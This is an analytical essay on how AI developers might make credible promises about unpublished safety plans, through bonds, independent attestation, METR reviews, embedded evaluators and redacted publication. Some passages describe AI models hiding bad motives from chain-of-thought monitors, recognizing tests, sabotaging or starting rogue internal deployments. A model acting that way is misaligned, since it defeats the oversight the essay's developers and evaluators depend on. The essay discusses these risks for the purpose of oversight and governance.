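Tied hands are most useful when the penalty is definite, which a developer can ensure by staking something on its claim. It could post a bond, which is money it forfeits if a judge finds the claim false. It could put assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until the developer meets agreed conditions. It could sign a contract that gives somebody the right to sue. Any of these arrangements can include a promise to halt training under a named condition, but a developer that makes only the promise stakes only its reputation.

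A bluffer gains the benefit of being believed and risks losing the stake if somebody finds out. Assuming that it keeps whatever it gained before then, a stake deters it when:

chance of detection × stake > benefit

If the benefit is 10 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the stake must be more than 50 to deter a bluffer. At a stake of 60, the bluffer expects to lose 12 to gain 10. Doubling the chance of detection would halve the stake needed, so better monitoring can replace a larger stake.

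Suppose there is a 5% chance that a judge wrongly finds an honest developer in breach and it loses its stake. With a stake of 60, it expects to lose 3 of the 10 it gains from being believed, so it still comes out 7 ahead. With a stake of 250, it expects to lose 12.5, so it would not offer the stake. Under these assumptions, only stakes between 50 and 200 separate honest developers from bluffers, because larger ones deter honest developers and smaller ones fail to deter bluffers. If the judge is as likely to condemn an honest developer as a dishonest one, no stake can separate them.

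Tying up money also has a cost. If the developer must set aside 60 in cash that could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the bond costs it 3 a year on top of the risk of a mistaken verdict. After two years the developer is only 1 better off, and after three years it is 2 worse off. A plan for superintelligence might well run longer than three years. A penalty due only after a breach avoids this cost, but somebody has to collect it.

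### Who would judge, and in time

A judge could use internal documents to settle a bet on whether a board had adopted a plan. A bet that the plan will work is much less reliable, because if it fails there may be no functioning court to award the money and no one able to use it.

Stakes therefore have to depend on events well before a catastrophe. A developer could lose its bond if it missed a date for reporting test results, refused an agreed inspection, or continued a training run after a model failed a specified test. Any of these would show, while there was still time to respond, that the developer wasn't following its plan, though it wouldn't prove that the plan was bad.

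Someone must also decide whether the event has happened. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts leave cases out and are expensive to enforce, and that mediators may have interests of their own. A plan for an unprecedented technology would leave out many cases. The company could argue that the test it failed was badly designed, or that the run it continued was technically a new one. It would be unwise to let the company settle such arguments, or to let a rival bring the accusations if it would receive the forfeited bond. A court or a panel of experts with no claim on the money would be better placed to decide, if it could see the unpublished plan.

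The last problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a court could take at most $30 billion from a developer, and the chance of detecting a bluff is 0.2. No stake could then deter a bluff worth more than $6 billion. If the chance of detection were 0.8, the limit would be $24 billion. A company close to bankruptcy is especially hard to deter, because most of the penalty would fall on its creditors.

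American coal mining shows how bonds can work and how they can fail. Since 1977, federal law has required surface mining companies to post a bond before they dig, which the regulator releases once they have restored the land. Anyone can visit the site to check the restoration. But some states accepted a large company's own financial strength in place of money from a third party, and several of the biggest coal companies then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

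A court order to stop training could be a stronger penalty than a fine because its effect isn't limited by how much money the company has. It requires a court that can act quickly and a contract or law that gives the court the power to issue the order.

### Proposals and existing promises

No large AI developer is publicly known to have staked money or legal rights on a claim about an unpublished safety plan. A private contract might include such a stake, but it could do little to persuade outsiders who don't know about it.

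Companies have made many promises without staking anything on them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, but it didn't specify who would decide whether the condition had been met or any penalty for breaking the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that the White House secured from 15 leading companies in 2023, on issues such as security and public reporting. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

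*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices, called flexHEGs, that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips, with less reliance on courts. An owner could commit its devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and could not cancel early. The devices could also prove to others that the commitment was in place. Two rival developers could each agree to be bound if the other was, and each could promise to renew some time before its current commitment ran out. If one planned to back out, its failure to renew would reveal this while it was still bound.

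This would suit a promise not to train a model above a certain size, because a device could measure the amount of computation. It would work much less well for a promise to stop if a model starts deceiving its supervisors, since people would first have to agree on how to recognize deception. The devices would also constrain only the chips that contained them, so outsiders would need to know whether the developer had others.

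### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause development shows how well a commitment works when only the company's reputation is at stake. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

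Anthropic's published promise named both a condition and a response, which made it one of the most specific safety promises any developer had made. But Anthropic judged for itself whether the condition had been met, and it had no obligation to anyone if it changed its mind.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with some outside review, and an appendix lists commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

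Anthropic's main reasons for dropping its safety pledge concerned other companies and governments. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that a unilateral pause makes no sense while competitors are racing ahead, and that Anthropic has to stay relevant to influence safety standards.

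These arguments are serious, because the world could become more dangerous if one careful company stops and several less careful ones don't. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little unless it still applies when pausing hurts the company.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

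Anthropic's own employees gave some outsiders the impression that its Responsible Scaling Policy was a firm promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that in almost every conversation he had with staff about the policy, they contrasted it with vaguer promises the company might have made. They told him it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him had been consistent. An outsider who relied on the employees would have thought the promise much firmer than someone who had read the exit clause did.

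Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a reader willing to give Yudkowsky credit asked where he had said so in advance.

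It is hard to find any material cost to Anthropic from the change. No contract or bond required it to pay anything. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, noted that the change came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. Because of that timing, the funding doesn't show how investors reacted, but it gives some idea of how much a company in Anthropic's position might have risked by pausing. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakening of pause commitments across the industry as "moving the goalposts". They still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+ overall, Axios reported.

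Anthropic did lose the trust of some observers, and it may have lost recruits or political influence in ways that outsiders can't measure. Other developers were harmed too. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't, and a company that sincerely promised to pause today would be less likely to be believed.

The stake formula helps explain why reputation was not enough. Detection was certain, because Anthropic announced the change itself, so the penalty only had to exceed the benefit of dropping the promise. Yoder's work suggests why it probably didn't. Audiences tend to punish leaders less for abandoning a promise of restraint than for abandoning a threat, and in some experiments they don't punish the broken promise at all. Investors who want a company to grow have little reason to object when it permits itself to continue.

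Punishment also requires an alternative. Yoder notes that allies can discipline an unreliable state only if they could realistically leave it. Customers or employees angry with Anthropic could have moved to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, but the institute's reviewers found that those companies had also weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

Anthropic may have meant its 2023 commitment to pause and expected governments or rivals to follow its example, so the episode doesn't prove that it was bluffing. But a developer that always intended to keep going could have published the same policy and withdrawn it just as easily. The policy's version history lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026. Outsiders could have learned more about how firmly the company meant the commitment if the policy had required a year's notice before weakening it, since a developer that expected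 to need the exit soon would have been reluctant to accept the delay.

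## Letting an independent reader vouch for the plan

Anthropic was the only judge of its own promise to pause, which is one reason the promise reassured outsiders so little. A developer that won't publish its safety plan can do better by letting an independent party that outsiders trust read the plan and report on it publicly. Such a report is called an attestation. Kaminsky's private briefing of two doubters worked much like this. No large AI developer is publicly known to have arranged an attestation for a plan that extends to superintelligence, but several have let outsiders examine their models and safety reports.

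### Choosing and paying the reader

A developer that picks its own reader can quietly try several and publish only a favorable verdict, which makes the praise weaker evidence that the plan is sound. Suppose a competent reader would praise a sound plan 70% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, since experts disagree about what would work. Praise from a single reader then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the developer tries three readers who judge independently, at least one will praise a sound plan 97% of the time and a poor plan 66% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The developer can avoid this by naming the reader before the reading starts and agreeing that the verdict will be published whatever it is.

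Payment matters for a similar reason, because a reader who hopes the developer will hire them again has a motive to be lenient. Even an unpaid reader can depend on the developer for access to the plan.

### From reading to publication

A company could write an impressive plan the week before the independent reader visits, so the reader should also ask for earlier drafts, board minutes and an example of a decision the plan changed. Private conversations with staff would show whether anyone uses the plan.

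If the reader publishes the questions in advance, outsiders can see which ones go unanswered. Two readers would probably give the same answer to "Does the plan name a test result that would stop training, and say who has the authority to stop it?", which makes it a better question than "Is the plan responsible?"

The developer can fairly remove trade secrets from the reader's statement, but it should have no power over the conclusions, and the reader should be free to say that a deletion hides something important. The published statement also needs to cover what the developer refused to show, who paid for the review, and any disagreement among the readers.

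Even under ideal terms, a reader can vouch for some of the five propositions much more easily than others.

| Proposition | What a reader could state | What the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan exists | I read a complete, dated document | The document |
| It covers superintelligence | It runs from current models to superintelligence and includes conditions for stopping | The document and some technical knowledge |
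| Leadership has adopted it | The board approved this version, and managers use it | Minutes, budgets and staff interviews |
| It would work | I find its main assumptions plausible, with these doubts | Evidence about systems that don't exist yet |
| The company would follow it | The company has followed it so far | Records of decisions where following it was expensive |

The first three are matters of record. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a written plan exists, and that a reader would confirm one 95% of the time if it did and 2% of the time if it didn't. A confirmation raises the probability to 92%. A reader's praise for the plan's soundness is much weaker evidence. With the ratio of 2.3 above, it would raise a 20% probability that the plan would work to 37%, or to only 27% if the developer had picked the most favorable of three readers.

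The last proposition is a prediction about how people will act under pressure. In 2024, a careful reader could have truthfully confirmed that Anthropic had a policy of pausing under certain conditions and that its leaders had adopted it. That confirmation would have given outsiders little evidence about whether the policy would last until 2026.

### Why a certifier may say very little

Honest readers may still choose to reveal less than they know. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn a seller's private information and decide how much of it to tell buyers. He showed that in some settings a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains.

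A simplified example shows why. Suppose again that plan quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that a certifier charges a fee to publish a plan's exact quality. The fee works like the publication cost c in the earlier disclosure model, so only developers with plans worth more than twice the fee will pay it. The most profitable fee is 0.25. At that price, half of developers pay, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per developer.

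Now suppose the certifier passes every developer who pays, and announces only that they passed. If outsiders assume the worst about any developer without a certificate, every developer will pay up to 0.5, the average quality. The certifier earns four times as much, and outsiders learn nothing about which plans are good.

The nonprofits that examine AI companies aren't trying to maximize fees, so the model doesn't describe them directly. But it does show why outsiders should ask what a developer had to do to pass, since "We have reviewed the plan and it meets our standards" may mean only that the plan exists.

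Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But in his model, certifiers compete over how much they disclose. If certifiers can distort their findings and the people they examine choose among them, the certifiers may compete by being lenient instead.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

That seems to have happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its license, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the factories still chose and paid their auditors. The factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the likely cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

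Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by repeating them on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

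Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do so, a drop of 23 percentage points. Comparing reports from audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because owners expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

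The experiment tested the changes as a package, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each one contributed. They thought the changes supported each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

An independent body could assign readers to AI developers in the same way and pay the readers from a fund that every developer contributes to. Sometimes a second reader could examine the same plan without seeing the first reader's notes. This should work well for checking whether a plan exists, what it covers and whether the board adopted it. It would work less well for judging whether the plan is sound, because two readers might share the same mistaken assumption, whereas a back-checker in Gujarat could measure the smoke again.

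### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The closest AI companies have come to attestation is a series of reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

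METR saw the full report, the redacted version, and a draft of the internal review. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One item concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes less reliable if training rewards the model for making its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the published text could not have prompted that correction.

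METR also reviewed the deletions, which Anthropic had marked in place, and agreed that the removed details were either open to misuse or commercially sensitive. It asked Anthropic to summarize some deleted information about differences between models, and Anthropic added some detail.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic had been overconfident about its ability to notice a misaligned model. A model might learn to recognize a test, or to hide a bad motive, without writing out the thought. METR's final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier issues.

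The checks on Anthropic's honesty were weaker. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into the models. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication, though METR says the company changed nothing.

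METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

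A reader willing to criticize developers in public is more believable when it agrees with them. But these reviews all covered particular models and arguments about their risks, and METR did not report reading a plan for superintelligence in any of them.

### A review that companies could leave quietly

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

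The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their private information. Unraveling can't work unless outsiders can see who has declined to disclose, and they would never have known if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

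METR also disclosed other compromises. It needed good relationships with the companies, and this affected how hard it pushed back on deletions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although these would help an outsider decide which developer to trust.

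METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. The access probably matters more than the free use, because a developer can find another reader, or do without one, more easily than METR can find another frontier developer to study.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence.

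The companies initially offered less generous terms. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

By October 15, Anthropic had settled terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow deletions. METR may challenge these deletions in public without revealing the deleted material.

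Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Payment is a concern with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will fund its work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

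METR's access would probably let it find out whether Anthropic's staff were working from an end-to-end plan, but the reported terms don't include looking for one.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
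- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and reward.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful questions, and some of the terms are well designed. As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask for deletions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

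Critics objected that this was far from the access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticized OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator.

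Mowshowitz welcomed the program but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their announced tasks also don't include reading a plan for superintelligence. The program could therefore produce excellent evidence about OpenAI's current models without testing any of the five propositions about such a plan.

### Audits under an accord or a law

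Political pressure has also pushed developers toward outside review. In late September, the heads of leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the accord encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that nobody had settled who would pay, how much access evaluators would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI said it had committed to accepting independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could assess those controls thoroughly without asking what the company would do about superintelligence.

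An audit required by law, as in Illinois's SB 315, is harder for a developer to escape than a voluntary one, but its value here depends on what the auditor must examine. An auditor who only has to check whether a company follows its published safety framework can provide good evidence of that, but has no reason to read an unpublished plan. A legislature that wanted auditors to attest to such plans would have to require the company either to show the auditor its plan for superintelligence or to state that it has none.

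### Shah's case for auditors over promises

Rohin Shah thinks expert auditors are a better way to hold companies to account than firm public commitments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in December 2025, he argued that a company can get out of a commitment it announced in a blog post, and that keeping one may be a bad idea because the research changes. A few years earlier, some researchers had wanted to add more writing about alignment to models' training data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. Many now want to filter it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. A company that had firmly committed to adding this writing would have been bound to keep doing so.

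Shah would prefer a few outside experts to spend a lot of time inside a company, look closely at what it does and publish a report, probably with some redactions. He agreed with a comparison to central banks, whose specialists talk constantly to the banks they supervise. Such experts can respond to details that nobody foresaw when writing a rule. He was less sure that the political climate would allow this arrangement.

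Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which supports his point that promises don't bind. But auditors also need a standard to check against. If a company can revise its approach whenever its staff think best, an expert may find each version reasonable and never notice that the conditions for stopping have been getting weaker. A dated plan helps even if the company is free to change it, because the auditor can ask why the company made each change and report the ones that loosened a limit.

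Shah also recognized the risk of leaks. He thought many outside evaluators would have weaker information security than Google, which matters when the material concerns biological weapons or valuable algorithms. This is a reason to have the reader review a sensitive plan on the developer's premises, though that makes the reader somewhat less independent.

Very few people are also qualified to do the reading. They need to understand frontier AI well enough to find a flaw in a plan, and many people with that knowledge work for a developer, used to, or would like to. Even good readers can run out of time. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI over a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A written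 plan would be far shorter than the records of that attack, so a few people could read it properly, but checking whether the company follows it would again involve more material than they had time to review.

Confidentiality can also hide disagreement. If four of five readers find a plan plausible and the fifth thinks it would end in disaster, a joint statement that the panel "found the plan plausible, with some reservations" would be accurate but badly misleading. Each reader should be able to publish a separate verdict, even if it contains no technical detail.

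### Employees as witnesses

A developer's own staff may have read more of a private safety plan than any outside reader, but many of them own shares in the company. Their praise may be sincere, but they would have a financial reason to praise a poor plan too. People who lose faith in a company's approach also tend to leave, so those who remain are more likely to approve of it. If staff would praise a sound plan 80% of the time and a poor one 65% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so their praise is only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

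Criticism from the same people is stronger evidence because it goes against their interests. For example, Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Giving up money to resign is a costly signal of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later backed down and he kept it. Someone with a minor grievance is unlikely to have taken that risk. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, according to NDTV, so he also had money to lose.

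Outsiders should still look at exactly what these people said. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. This bears mainly on whether the company would follow a good plan, and a plan could still exist. Coxon warned about the race to superintelligence, but it was Hubinger who explicitly said that Anthropic lacked a plan. A resignation shows only that the person believes the warning, and they may be wrong or may not have seen every document. They may also give up less than it seems, since a well-known AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job.

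Employees also have reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, silence from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that all is well than it would be if they felt safe speaking.

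An outside reader could avoid some of these problems by privately interviewing a random sample of employees. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, according to Reuters. Suppose a developer claims that its leadership has adopted an end-to-end plan, and that at least half of the researchers working on its most advanced models should know about it. If that were true, and the reader picked ten of those researchers at random and they answered honestly, the chance that none had heard of the plan would be at most about one in a thousand. The test wouldn't work if the company chose which researchers to interview.

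## Publishing part of a plan or sealing it for later

Outsiders who depend on an independent reader, even a good one, are still relying on someone else's judgment. A developer can let them judge some of its plan directly through partial publication, which means releasing the plan with its sensitive parts removed or only outlined. For the parts it holds back, it can publish a short code that will later prove what they contained. Both methods take little effort, but they let the developer choose what outsiders see and when, unless it gives up some of that choice in advance.

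### A plan before and after redaction

Much of an end-to-end plan consists of decisions rather than techniques, and a developer can usually publish the decisions. The table shows a plan for an imaginary developer. It is much shorter than a real plan would be, but it includes the parts that matter most to an outsider.

| Part of the plan | Private version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Monitors that compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts | Our monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts. *Method removed: it would help a model evade the monitors.* |
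| Order of steps | Automate alignment research with a new training method, then let models design their successors | Automate alignment research, then let models design their successors. *Training method removed: trade secret.* |
| Decision point | Before each tenfold increase in training computation, next due in March | Before each tenfold increase in training computation. *Date removed: commercially sensitive.* |
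| Who decides | The board's safety committee, by majority vote | Unchanged |
| Evidence that would change course | Two outside teams fail to reproduce the monitors' results | Unchanged |
| Condition for stopping | The monitors catch fewer than 90% of attempts in a test of four named kinds of sabotage | The monitors catch fewer than 90% of attempts in a private test. *Kinds of sabotage removed: a model could prepare for them.* |

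A reader of the published version can already find a contradiction. The plan assumes that the monitors catch 95% of attempts, but the developer would stop only if they caught fewer than 90%. At 92%, it would continue even though the assumption had failed. The reader can also ask whether the company could survive the one attempt in ten that it is prepared to miss.

The plan also has no condition for restarting after a stop, and it ends when models begin designing their successors, so it isn't end-to-end. Readers can make these criticisms without secret information, which supports the 2022 request for plans with the sensitive parts blurred. But they can't tell whether the monitors catch 95% of planted attempts, or whether a real attempt would look like a planted one.

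### Showing only the best parts

The imaginary developer was unusually honest in publishing parts of its plan that made it look bad. A real developer could remove the embarrassing parts and say they were too sensitive to publish.

Suppose a plan has ten parts, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, the best three parts would score 0.82 and the other seven 0.36. A developer that published only the best three would make the plan look much better than its overall average of 0.5. The weakest part would average 0.09, and it may matter most, since a single failed part can ruin a plan.

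Outsiders should therefore ask what a developer removed and what rule it followed. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) said it deleted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The misuse criterion is fairly easy to apply, but the commercial one requires the company to weigh its own interests against the public's, so it helped that METR checked the deletions.

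A fixed template would give developers less choice about what to publish. If every developer had to fill in the same six headings, a blank under "condition for stopping" would be obvious and hard to explain as a trade secret. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used structured safety cases. A plan for superintelligence could borrow the structure, although much of the evidence wouldn't exist yet.

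Templates can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A METR researcher complained in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that evaluators had to explain in advance how each piece of information they wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. They therefore couldn't ask companies to describe their training in detail and then follow up on anything odd. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

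Redaction can also delay useful criticism, even when the deletions are justified. The researcher said that for months, while companies were deciding what to delete from METR's Frontier Risk Report, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many considerations it had missed.

### How far the published documents reach

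The published document that looks furthest ahead may be *The Checklist*, a 2024 personal statement by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic. It describes what his company, or one like it, would need to accomplish in three periods. In the first, AI can't yet replace people in every job they can do remotely. In the second, AI can replace them in all of those jobs and does much of the safety research. In the third, the best models are broadly superhuman.

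Bowman said that he was not committing Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least some of the piece. He described it as a snapshot of internal discussions, shared with permission. It is good evidence that people at Anthropic were thinking about superintelligence in 2024, but not that the leadership had adopted a plan.

*The Checklist* also shows how publishing an assumption lets outsiders challenge it. Its first item is keeping up with the most capable AI, because Bowman thought safety research depends heavily on access to frontier technology. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger can dispute that assumption without seeing any private research.

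The 2025 paper by Shah's team at Google DeepMind is more explicit about its assumptions, including that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort put into them. If they did, the team might have no chance to test its defenses on slightly weaker systems first. Because the paper states this assumption, outsiders know that signs of such a jump should worry them. But the paper leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work, and because it is research rather than company policy, it doesn't oblige Google to stop at any point.

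In its official documents, Anthropic has not looked as far ahead as Bowman did, but it has recorded more decisions. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) called it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers. It listed the security, monitoring and alignment measures it expected to have mostly in place by then. The roadmap does not cover what Anthropic would do if those systems began building a superintelligence.

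The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy adds a condition for stopping. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

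A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic could publish all this without giving rivals anything to copy, which makes it harder for other developers to argue that their stopping conditions must stay secret.

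Anthropic also admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It expects that it often won't know whether the conditions about competitors apply. A developer that wanted to continue could exploit either of these gaps.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are longer but deal mainly with existing models. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition considered misalignment risk only from present models, including the risk that they might corrupt later ones. The February edition did have a section called "Our current strategy". Its subheadings in the published table of contents concern beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world.

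OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, along with some internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May and said it explained how the company's practices matched new legal requirements in California and Europe. A document written for that purpose is unlikely to contain a plan for superintelligence.

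### What Anthropic deleted and changed

Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every deletion from a public Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason for each. The policy also requires a full outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the deletions prevent the public from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, decide whether the deletions have that effect. The trust can also request an outside review in other cases.

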